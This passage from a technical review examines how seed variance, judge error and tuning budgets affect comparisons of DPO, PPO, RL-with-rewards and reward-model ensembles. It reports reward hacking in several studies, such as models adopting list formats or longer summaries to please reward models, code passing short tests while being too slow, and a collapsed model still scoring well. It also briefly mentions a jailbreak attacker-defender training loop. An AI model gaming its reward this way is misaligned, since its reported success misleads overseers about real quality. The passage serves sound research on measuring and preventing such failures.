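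The paper's error bars appear to reflect the limited number of test prompts rather than variation between training runs. IPO's win rate on the 8B model, without the length adjustment, is 24.4% with a spread of 1.3 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a 24.4% win rate would have a standard error of 1.5 points if each comparison were simply won or lost, and slightly less with graded verdicts. The quoted spread is therefore about what sampling error from the prompts alone would produce. The paper describes no repeated training of its language models, and according to a caption, each point in its plot of the 8B and 3B grids is a single run. Its mathematics results are averaged over four seeds, but the untrained base model also has a spread there, so those seeds probably control how the models sample their answers.

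The error bars can help a reader judge whether one finished model would beat another on new prompts, but not whether ORPO would still narrowly beat IPO if someone retrained both. The claim about groups is safer because each group contains four separately trained models, so the effects of lucky and unlucky seeds partly cancel out.

### Why PPO and DPO change places

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) included reinforcement learning in a larger comparison. They trained 2B Gemma models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using seventeen algorithms by their count. For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one setting specific to the algorithm. In the final test, a larger 7B judge compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200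 prompts. The table shows how often each algorithm's model won.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline (a simpler relative of PPO) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning (imitating the best of several answers) | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The paper describes the first five methods as consistently top-performing, but IPO barely beat the SFT model on the second task. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so most of the ranking among the top methods is uncertain. PPO's gap of about ten points behind DPO is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, especially because it appears on both tasks.

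The judge is a further problem, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70% of the time, and a true difference of ten points between two algorithms would shrink to four. GRPO's 75% exceeds that limit. This may be due to chance in the selection of prompts, or the judge's mistakes may favour some trained models. If they do, the ranking partly measures how well each algorithm suits the judge.

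The paper never mentions seeds, so it is unclear whether the team repeated any configuration with different ones. It reports more than 3,500 training runs, but 27 settings for each of 17 algorithms in three experiments account for only 1,377. The extra runs could be repeats, failures or a wider search. Several of the best settings use a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is not in the stated grid, so at least part of the search was wider than described.

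*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) both found that PPO outperformed DPO. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the first paper, summarized its results for Llama 2 13B in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter. DPO on Anthropic's data added 1.3 points to the average score. DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences generated by a language model, added 2.9 points, and switching to PPO on the same data added another 1.2. Better data therefore added at least 1.6 points, more than the change of algorithm did. More broadly, Lambert thinks variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do.

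The studies also compared different setups under the same names. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences on the model's own answers during training. This removes one of PPO's usual advantages over DPO, that it learns from fresh answers. Ivison's team also tried a larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, but it brought no reliable improvement. Spangher and colleagues used one with 2 billion parameters and note that training with a reward model gets harder when both it and the model being trained are small.

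Equal tuning budgets may also have put PPO at a disadvantage. The third hyperparameter in its grid was the sampling temperature, so the search did not cover the clipping limit or the training of the value model. PPO has more settings than DPO, so 27 combinations cover a smaller share of its possible configurations. It also has many implementation details, and a mistake in one can lower every score in the grid. Lambert reports that his team's PPO code had less success on other base models than on Llama 2, so even a working implementation that beats DPO on one base model may not do so on another.

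### Best scores and typical scores

Most comparisons report the best score in a grid of hyperparameter settings, but a user who can do only a few runs may never find the best setting. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore compared results across the whole grid for DPO, SimPO and their own length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's score in the training loss by its number of tokens. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference data about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, and scored the answers with a reward model.

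DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's average reward score was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and length-normalized DPO's was 0.3% higher. DPO's best model won 47.5% of the time against SimPO's best. DPO won only 44.3% of the time when the comparison used each method's 75th-percentile model, meaning the one that beat three quarters of the other settings in its grid. Many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model.

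The comparison of best scores slightly favoured SimPO, which was tested with 24 combinations of β and γ, while DPO was tested with five values of β. More attempts tend to raise the maximum but do not alone raise the 75th percentile, so SimPO's lead at that percentile is better evidence that it is easier to tune. But percentiles depend on the limits of the grid, since adding several useless values of β lowers the typical score without changing the best one. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until results levelled off or became extremely variable, which is a reasonable rule but can treat methods differently.

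In Gorbatovski's grids, methods with a reference model were generally more stable across settings than those without one, the reverse of what the contrast between DPO and SimPO suggests. The ranking also depends on whether it uses best or typical scores. On the 8B model, ORPO had the highest single score of the eight methods, but its average over its three best settings was the lowest of the four pairwise methods.

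Settings can also stop suiting a method when an earlier stage of training changes. When Gorbatovski and colleagues cut the SFT data to 3% but kept the settings they had chosen using the full dataset, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. ASFT might have lost that lead if they had retuned every method.

### How much the seed matters

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured the seed's effect. They tuned DPO, IPO and SimPO separately, then trained an 8B model five times with each, changing only the seed. They also ran DPO five times with the same seed. The table shows their scores converted to percentage points. The last column averages AlpacaEval 2 and tests of mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.

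| Training | Average gain on AlpacaEval 2 | Standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2 | Standard deviation of the four-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, five seeds | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DPO, one seed repeated five times | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| IPO, five seeds | 30.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| SimPO, five seeds | 27.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Repeating DPO with the same seed produced as much variation as changing the seed, so fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model. The team attributes the same-seed variation to rounding and other system-level randomness. DPO looks much more stable than the other two methods, but it also changed the model far less on AlpacaEval 2, which left less room for its results to vary.

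These figures help interpret Gorbatovski's single runs, although the two teams used different starting models and training set-ups. If each of the eight methods had a standard deviation of 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, so the 1.4 points separating the four pairwise methods could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the observed gap is twice that. If each method instead had DPO's standard deviation of 0.6 points, the gap between the groups would almost certainly be real, and some differences within the pairwise group might be too. The conclusion about individual methods therefore depends heavily on which standard deviation applies, and only repeated runs in the original set-up would show that.

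### Random data selection and runs that collapse

Researchers also try to improve DPO through active selection, which means choosing the most informative pairs of answers for labelling. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an active method with random choice in online DPO, using three seeds for each combination of model, dataset and judge. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It took about 20 times as long per training cycle and brought no consistent improvement. On a 7B Qwen model with GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model (standard deviation 2.7 points) and active selection won 51.6% (standard deviation 1.4 points).

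An average can hide a collapse in a single run. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data with the Beaver safety reward model, random selection lowered accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Two nearly unchanged runs and one that lost about 28 points would give those figures. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged in the same setting, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may prevent collapses in fragile models.

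Three seeds are too few to establish that. If one of the six runs collapses by chance, there is a 50% chance that it used random selection. The pattern was reversed with Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and a weak reward model. There, active selection had the unstable runs and lost 9.4 points on average (standard deviation 18.9), while random selection gained 1.1 points.

A study that reports only win rates can count a collapsed model as a success. In one Gemma-2B example, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 training steps, yet the trained model's win rate was still above 70% when judged by the reward model used in training.

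### Gains that survive equal tuning

Whether to use preference training at all still matters when every method gets the same tuning. In Gorbatovski's experiments, the 8B SFT model scored 10.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and even the weakest of the eight preference methods doubled that. The variation between random seeds that Melikidze measured is far too small to account for this difference.

The advantage of pairwise losses also held up when Gorbatovski and colleagues changed the test and the formula for scoring answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers instead of a judge. All four pairwise methods averaged higher (31.5% to 32.8%) than all four pointwise ones (about 31%). They also tried two other scoring formulas from recent papers, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version scored higher both times, 31.6% to 29.2% and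 28.4% to 27.5%. On the 7B version of the model, the scores of the two types overlapped, as they had on Llama 3B.

Data selection can help too, despite the results with online DPO. Melikidze and colleagues developed two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, for choosing pairs from a pool of answers by 30 models. Both methods pick one answer with a high predicted reward and one that probably has a low reward. After DPO training, they raised the average of the four tests by 12.7 and 12.0 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Three older active methods had the same tuning budget and gained only 1.6 to 2.3 points, so tuning effort does not explain the new methods' lead over them. Oh and colleagues may have found no benefit because the candidates in online DPO all come from the same model, so they probably differ less in quality and choosing among them makes less difference.

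The loss function can change how useful a dataset is. The simpler approach of always pairing an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model gained 13.7 points with DPO, the largest gain of all, but did much worse with IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB were among the best with all three losses.

Repeating the selection and training with five seeds gave average gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both headline figures were well above these averages, as often happens when researchers report the best result of a search. The averages are still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

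## Reinforcement learning gains measured over several seeds

Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. A chance difference early in a run therefore changes what the model trains on later, and two runs can diverge widely. This effect is easiest to study when a program computes the reward, for example by checking the final answer to a math problem, because no reward model adds its own errors.

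### Published gains on small mathematics tests

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested models that other groups had trained and released. Many of those groups had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's small R1-Distill 1.5B model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same hardware and software and tuned the sampling settings for each one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten evaluation seeds for the two AIME competitions.

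| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
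| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly. II-Thought and FastCuRL did better on AIME'24 than on the newer AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. With ten evaluations per model, decoding noise gives the difference between two AIME averages a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so FastCuRL's 4.7-point lead on AIME'25 is borderline, while DeepScaleR's 8-point lead is clear.

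AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across evaluation seeds, although most of the AIME'24 values in its main results are between 2 and 9. One model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. The paper says scores generally differ by 1 to 2 points between evaluation frameworks, but one model scored 22.2 with one framework and 17.7 with another. Leaving out the chat template lowered scores, especially for instruction-tuned models, but some base models may do better without one. Using the same prompt format for base and instruction-tuned models can therefore make the gains from training look larger or smaller than they are.

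Some gains remained when measured over several seeds. Three reinforcement learning methods raised the base version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64.3% on MATH500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain far larger than the evaluation noise. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by stronger models brought some of the largest improvements. OpenThinker2, for example, scored 53.0% on AIME'24 and 41.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

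These seeds all control the evaluation, and each method has only one released model, so the re-test compares finished models, not training methods. Studies from 2026 repeat the training itself.

### Two rewards with three runs each

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given moment in a group conversation or stay silent. The model reasons in writing before it decides, and Mendi and Bent wanted to know whether a reward could make the decision depend more on that reasoning. One arm used an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The other used a faithfulness reward:

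reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently after its full reasoning than after only part of it, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision that depends on the rest of the reasoning therefore earns 1.3.

The result was checked by either cutting the reasoning off halfway or replacing it with neutral filler of the same length, then counting how many decisions changed. Before training, cutting changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points, or 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means the model keeps more of its original decisions with half of its real reasoning than with filler, so the content of the reasoning matters and not just the presence of text. The table shows the gap after each training run, with p-values from a test on the individual conversations.

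| Seed | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 (p = 0.020) | +0.080 (p = 0.00012) |
| 2 | −0.070 (p = 0.0015) | +0.110 (p = 0.000009) |
| 3 | +0.110 (p = 0.0000003) | +0.063 (p = 0.0013) |

The gap is statistically significant in every run, but with the accuracy reward it is clearly negative for one seed and clearly positive for another. Each p-value applies to a single trained model, so Mendi and Bent treat the run as the unit of replication when they compare rewards.

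The gap averages 0.029 for the accuracy reward and 0.084 for the faithfulness reward. The difference of 0.056 has a standard error of about 0.054, based on the spread between runs, so chance could easily explain it. A researcher who had trained only one model per reward would have seen the faithfulness reward ahead in six of the nine possible pairings, the accuracy reward ahead in two, and a tie in one. All six trained models had a smaller gap than the untrained model, so neither reward seems to have increased dependence on the reasoning.

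The design of the faithfulness reward may explain its failure. The reward has no filler control, so a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contains. Too little training is a less likely explanation. In the original runs, all answers earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Larger groups and more varied sampling reduced their share to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at the same point.

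Safety training can involve a feedback loop between two models. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternately trains an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that should refuse them. Successful attacks go into an archive, and the defender trains on some of them again in later rounds. Because one refusal may be luck, *DACE* estimates each archived attack's chance of success as (1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f), where s counts successes and f counts failures. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. One refusal lowers the estimate to about 0.5, and the attack is removed only after a second. This reduces the influence of decoding noise within a run, but training variance remains because the attacks in the archive depend on how both models happened to develop. A replication therefore has to restart the attacker and the defender together.

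### Random rewards as a control

A model's score can rise during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. For example, the model may learn to finish within the length limit. As a control, researchers can keep the prompts and training procedure but assign the reward for each answer by coin flip. If the score still rises, that rise cannot come from information about which answers are correct.

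Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards, and even rewards for incorrect answers, could improve Qwen2.5-Math, but helped other model families less consistently. One explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the test problems. Wu and colleagues later found evidence of this, and on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced lasting gains.

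A control that assigns rewards at random also needs several seeds. Rewards set by coin flip favour no answer on average. In a group of four answers, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1, and the two produce opposite updates. But each training run uses only one sequence of draws, and its updates may not cancel out, so some runs may strengthen a useful behaviour by chance while others damage the model.

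Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using OLMo-2 7B, an open model with many released intermediate checkpoints. They trained it for 500 steps on generated arithmetic word problems and tested it on 200 others. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent from four starting checkpoints. Three are from mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data.

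| Starting checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards, four seeds | Random rewards, eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | 61.5, 87.0, 89.0, 90.5 | 2.0 to 13.0 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | 98.5 to 100 | Four runs at 2.5 to 17.5, four at 59.0 to 77.5 |
| 9 billion tokens into mid-training | 19.0 | 22.5, 25.5, 26.5, 90.5 | Six runs at 0 to 20.0, then 55.0 and 78.0 |
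| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5 | 99.0 to 100 | 0 to 23.5 |

At the end of pre-training, every run with correct rewards beat every run with random rewards by a wide margin, so the reward's content clearly mattered. Single runs can still mislead badly. In the third row, a researcher with one run per arm could have found 22.5% with correct rewards and 78.0% with random ones. One flaw in the comparison is that the random-reward runs also included a small extra loss term.

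At the last checkpoint, none of the first eight random-reward runs scored above 23.5%, but three of the full 32 scored 38.0%, 75.5% and 78.0%. Another 15 dropped to 5% or less, and the average fell from 20.5% at the start to 14.0%. Reporting only the best run would have shown a gain of 57.5 points instead of the average loss of 6.5. If about three runs in 32 succeed, a study with eight seeds has a 45% chance of including no successful run.

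The choice of when to stop training has a similar effect. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, 35 of 96 random-reward runs reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. A team that keeps each run's best checkpoint would count more than twice as many successes as a team that keeps the last one.

Mao and colleagues compare two conditions by pairing the runs that share a seed. Their permutation test takes the score difference for each pair, tries every combination of signs for those differences, and calculates how often the total is at least as large as the observed total. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two conditions disagree.

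They applied the second test to an experiment in which random tokens replaced the mathematics questions. The prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem in one condition and omitted it in the other. With the instruction, 16 of 32 runs changed by more than ten points in either direction, compared with none without it (p = 0.00003). Only four of those 16 changes were gains, compared with no gains of that size without the instruction (p = 0.125). The experiment therefore gave strong evidence that the instruction made training less stable, but even 32 seeds per condition did not give strong evidence that it made improvement more likely.

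The high scores also depended on how the code extracted the answers. The main scorer accepted a number in several formats, while a strict scorer required the final line specified in the prompt. Of the 15 random-reward runs that ended at 50% or more, 11 scored zero on the strict test and the best scored 43%. Many of the extracted numbers were correct, so the gains were not simply false, but the models had not learned to do the task as instructed.

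The scoring method also affected the starting models' results. A checkpoint of the newer OLMo-3 scored 15.5%, partly because it answered the question and then wrote another question, and the scorer could take the wrong number from the extra text. When the scorer ignored everything after the first answer, the same model scored 53%. Training with correct rewards later raised its score to more than 90% under the original scoring, but some of that apparent gain in arithmetic may come from the model learning to stop after its answer.

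### Effects larger than the seed spread

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a mild form of reward hacking in competitive programming. They rewarded programs for passing tests, but in some conditions left out the tests with long inputs, so a program could earn the reward even if it was too slow for realistic use. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with three seeds for each of three rewards. The table compares the loosest and strictest rewards for the 32B model, with standard deviations across seeds. The two failure rates are for hard problems.

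| Outcome | Only tests with inputs up to 1,000 characters | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran out of time or memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Programs with wrong answers or crashes | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Solve rate on LiveCodeBench | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

The difference of 8.6 points in time and memory failures is about nine times its standard error, so seed variation is very unlikely to explain it. The strict reward made programs more efficient but more often incorrect. A program that runs out of time may also contain a hidden error, so Zheng and colleagues re-ran those programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge the ones that still failed. This relabelled 5% to 32% of the failures in each condition, but the trade-off remained, although it was not visible in the overall solve rate.

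The standard deviation of the solve rate across seeds was at most 0.5 points for the 32B model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7B model. This fits the idea that larger models are less sensitive to the seed, but the two models also came from different families and had different training before reinforcement learning, so size may not be the reason.

The spread depends on more than model size. Mao's model also has 7 billion parameters, but its four runs with correct rewards, started from the checkpoint at the end of pre-training, had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Zheng's team sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained the 7B model for 6,000 steps. Mao's team sampled four answers to one prompt per update and stopped after 500 updates, so each run depended on far fewer random draws. The starting checkpoint also matters. Starting from a checkpoint 5 billion tokens later, the same procedure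 gave a standard deviation of only 0.6 points because every run finished close to 100%.

The spread across seeds also depends on which outcome is measured, as it did for accuracy and gender bias in the 25 copies of BERT. For the 32B model trained on all tests, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the solve rate but 3.3 points for the rate of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems.

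## Reward model ensembles and the seeds their members share

When no program can check the answers, reinforcement learning depends on a reward model, whose training has its own seed. Over-optimization ruined two of the PPO runs at 1B, and one proposed protection against it is to train an ensemble of reward models with different seeds and combine their scores.

An ensemble can help in two ways. Errors that differ between members partly cancel in the average, and disagreement between members is a warning that an answer's score is uncertain. Both depend on the members making different mistakes. If each member's error has variance s² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k members has this variance:

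s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

Averaging five members with independent errors reduces the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 8%, and adding more members could not raise it above 11%.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules, where R_i is the score from member i:

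- mean: (1/k) × Σ R_i
- minimum: the lowest R_i
- mean minus variance: mean − λ × variance of the R_i

The weight λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. Suppose three members give answer A scores of 5, 4 and 0, and give answer B scores of 2.5, 2 and 1.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | A |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 1.50 | B |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | 2.53 | 1.98 | A |
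| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.92 | B |

The mean score is higher for A, although one member gives A a very low score. The third rule switches from A to B when λ rises above 0.22, so λ is another hyperparameter that can change what the language model learns.

The scores also need a common zero point. Training on preference pairs fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so two members could rank every answer identically while one scores them all ten points higher. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring member. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

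Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula, in which β is the strength of the KL penalty and the average runs over the members:

combined reward = −β × log(average of exp(−R_i ÷ β))

A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ is 1/(2β). With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in many runs, λ would be 50, at least a hundred times the values they report. Answer A would then score about −230, far below its lowest individual score. Hahami and colleagues point out that the normal approximation becomes too pessimistic when β is small, and they suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated members. They also let the strength of the caution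 about rewards differ from that of the KL penalty. Even then, a small ensemble measures disagreement poorly. With five members, the variance estimate is typically off by 71%.

### Five reward models from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a 7B reward model trained on human preferences, a cheaper substitute for human judgement called a gold reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers to train much smaller reward models, and later to score the answers that those models had selected or encouraged. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

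Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same hyperparameters. They differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights of the reward head (the final layer that outputs the score) and the order of the data. The team used the reward models in PPO and in best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest reward.

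Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score in best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The gain looks more modest when measured by win rate. With noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat those of single models in about 58% of comparisons under all three rules. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, ensembles using the mean won 72% of comparisons, and those using the mean minus variance won 74%.

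The two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus variance, mattered more for preventing over-optimization. In best-of-n with noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule but not with either cautious rule. In PPO, both cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

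The seed also affected whether each of the five members, used alone, led to over-optimization. Loss on held-out preference data did not predict which members would. The member with the highest loss was one of those that did not lead to over-optimization in best-of-n. A team that trained one reward model and checked only its held-out loss could not have known whether it would lead to over-optimization.

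The main PPO comparison covers three PPO seeds, but each configuration appears to have only one ensemble. The standard deviations beside the win rates measure the spread across the five single models used as opponents. A stronger test of whether ensembles help would also replicate the ensemble, by training several sets of five reward models.

### Varying the pretraining seed

In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found little use for this kind of ensemble. They fine-tuned several copies of one language model on human comparisons of summaries. The copies started with different final layers, and each trained on a random half of the comparisons. They then used disagreement between the copies to decide which comparisons people should label next. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate, over five seeds,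 than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth and measured the ensemble's error against them. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also noted that random selection might be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarization.

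To test the suspicion about pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Each model had a different seed, which controlled its starting weights and its sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tuning ensemble combines five that share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

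The 3B reward models had similar accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries, two of the models scored the same one highest 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% of the time if they did not.

With best-of-64, summaries chosen by a single 3B reward model beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time on average. Using the mean rule, the fine-tuning ensemble reached 87.3% and the pretraining ensemble 90.0%, and the order was the same at the two smaller sizes. More than half of the total gain required separate pretraining, which takes far more compute than repeating the fine-tuning. The result supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, although it concerns the quality of the chosen summaries, not the choice of comparisons to label.

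Neither kind of ensemble removed reward hacking. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. This happened with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led them to copy longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers. All members rewarded these habits, so a cautious rule that penalizes disagreement could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

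### How the KL penalty and the judge change the conclusion

The advantage of separate pretraining also depends on the KL penalty. The table shows the average score of summaries after reinforcement learning with 770-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule. A T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters scored the summaries.

| KL penalty | Pretraining ensemble | Fine-tuning ensemble | Average single model |
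|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

A researcher who tested only penalties of 0.3 or more would conclude that ensembles make no difference, because the language model barely moves from its starting point and has little chance to exploit any reward model's errors. At 0.01, the pretraining ensemble is clearly ahead. Reducing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score for the fine-tuning ensemble and the single models, a sign of over-optimization, but still raised it for the pretraining ensemble.

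The pattern is less consistent with the 3B reward models. Under the mean rule, the two ensembles scored almost the same at a penalty of 0.01 (2.37 and 2.36), and the fine-tuning ensemble was slightly ahead at 0.03 and 0.1. Under the median rule, the pretraining ensemble led by 0.22 at 0.01. The published scores don't show how much results vary across repeated PPO runs, so differences of about 0.1 could be due to chance. Models trained with the same penalty can also end up at different distances from the SFT model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compare reward and distance together, and they found the pretraining ensembles consistently better on that comparison.

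*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious training on fixed data, which kept the model closer to its reference, made reward hacking worse in later online training. The paper used three reward models trained on resampled data as its reward.

The choice of judge matters because a judge can share the reward models' errors. The large T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues then compared answers using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. Its judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as models moved further from the SFT model. Ensembles still beat single reward models in best-of-n. The pretraining ensemble's lead over the fine-tuning ensemble was significant for summaries (p < 0.001) but not for helpfulness.

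This helps explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias it had, such as toward long answers, counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained on human preferences and looked for specific recurring flaws in the output. Gold models are still in use. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) evaluates its experiments on the UltraFeedback dataset with a 13B reward model trained on the same dataset.

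### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and computing time needed for scoring. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced both by giving one 1.3B model three reward heads and taking the minimum of their scores. Each extra head adds only a few thousand weights, whereas each extra member of a full ensemble adds 1.3 billion. In PPO with noisy training labels, averaged over three seeds, the multi-head model reached about the same gold score as the full ensemble, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model.

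The multi-head model and the full ensemble tied, but the full ensemble took about nine times as much reward model training, because each of its members had three passes through the data and the multi-head model needed only one. When the team gave each member a single pass, the full ensemble no longer prevented over-optimization, so a comparison with equal training would have favoured the multi-head model.

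The result is surprising if ensembles work because of diversity, since heads on a shared network should make even more similar errors than separately fine-tuned models. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that they had more success than Gleave and Irving because the questions in their dataset were more varied. Their gold model also came from the same model family as the reward models, so errors that the models shared may have gone unnoticed. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites two studies of other efficient designs. In one, ensembles of small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters) worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of heads. The other averages the members' weights into one model.

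### How much reward model scores vary with the seed

Reward models also have leaderboards, where a new model may lead by a point or two. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8B reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six categories. They also repeated one seed five times. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

| Category | Five seeds | One seed repeated five times |
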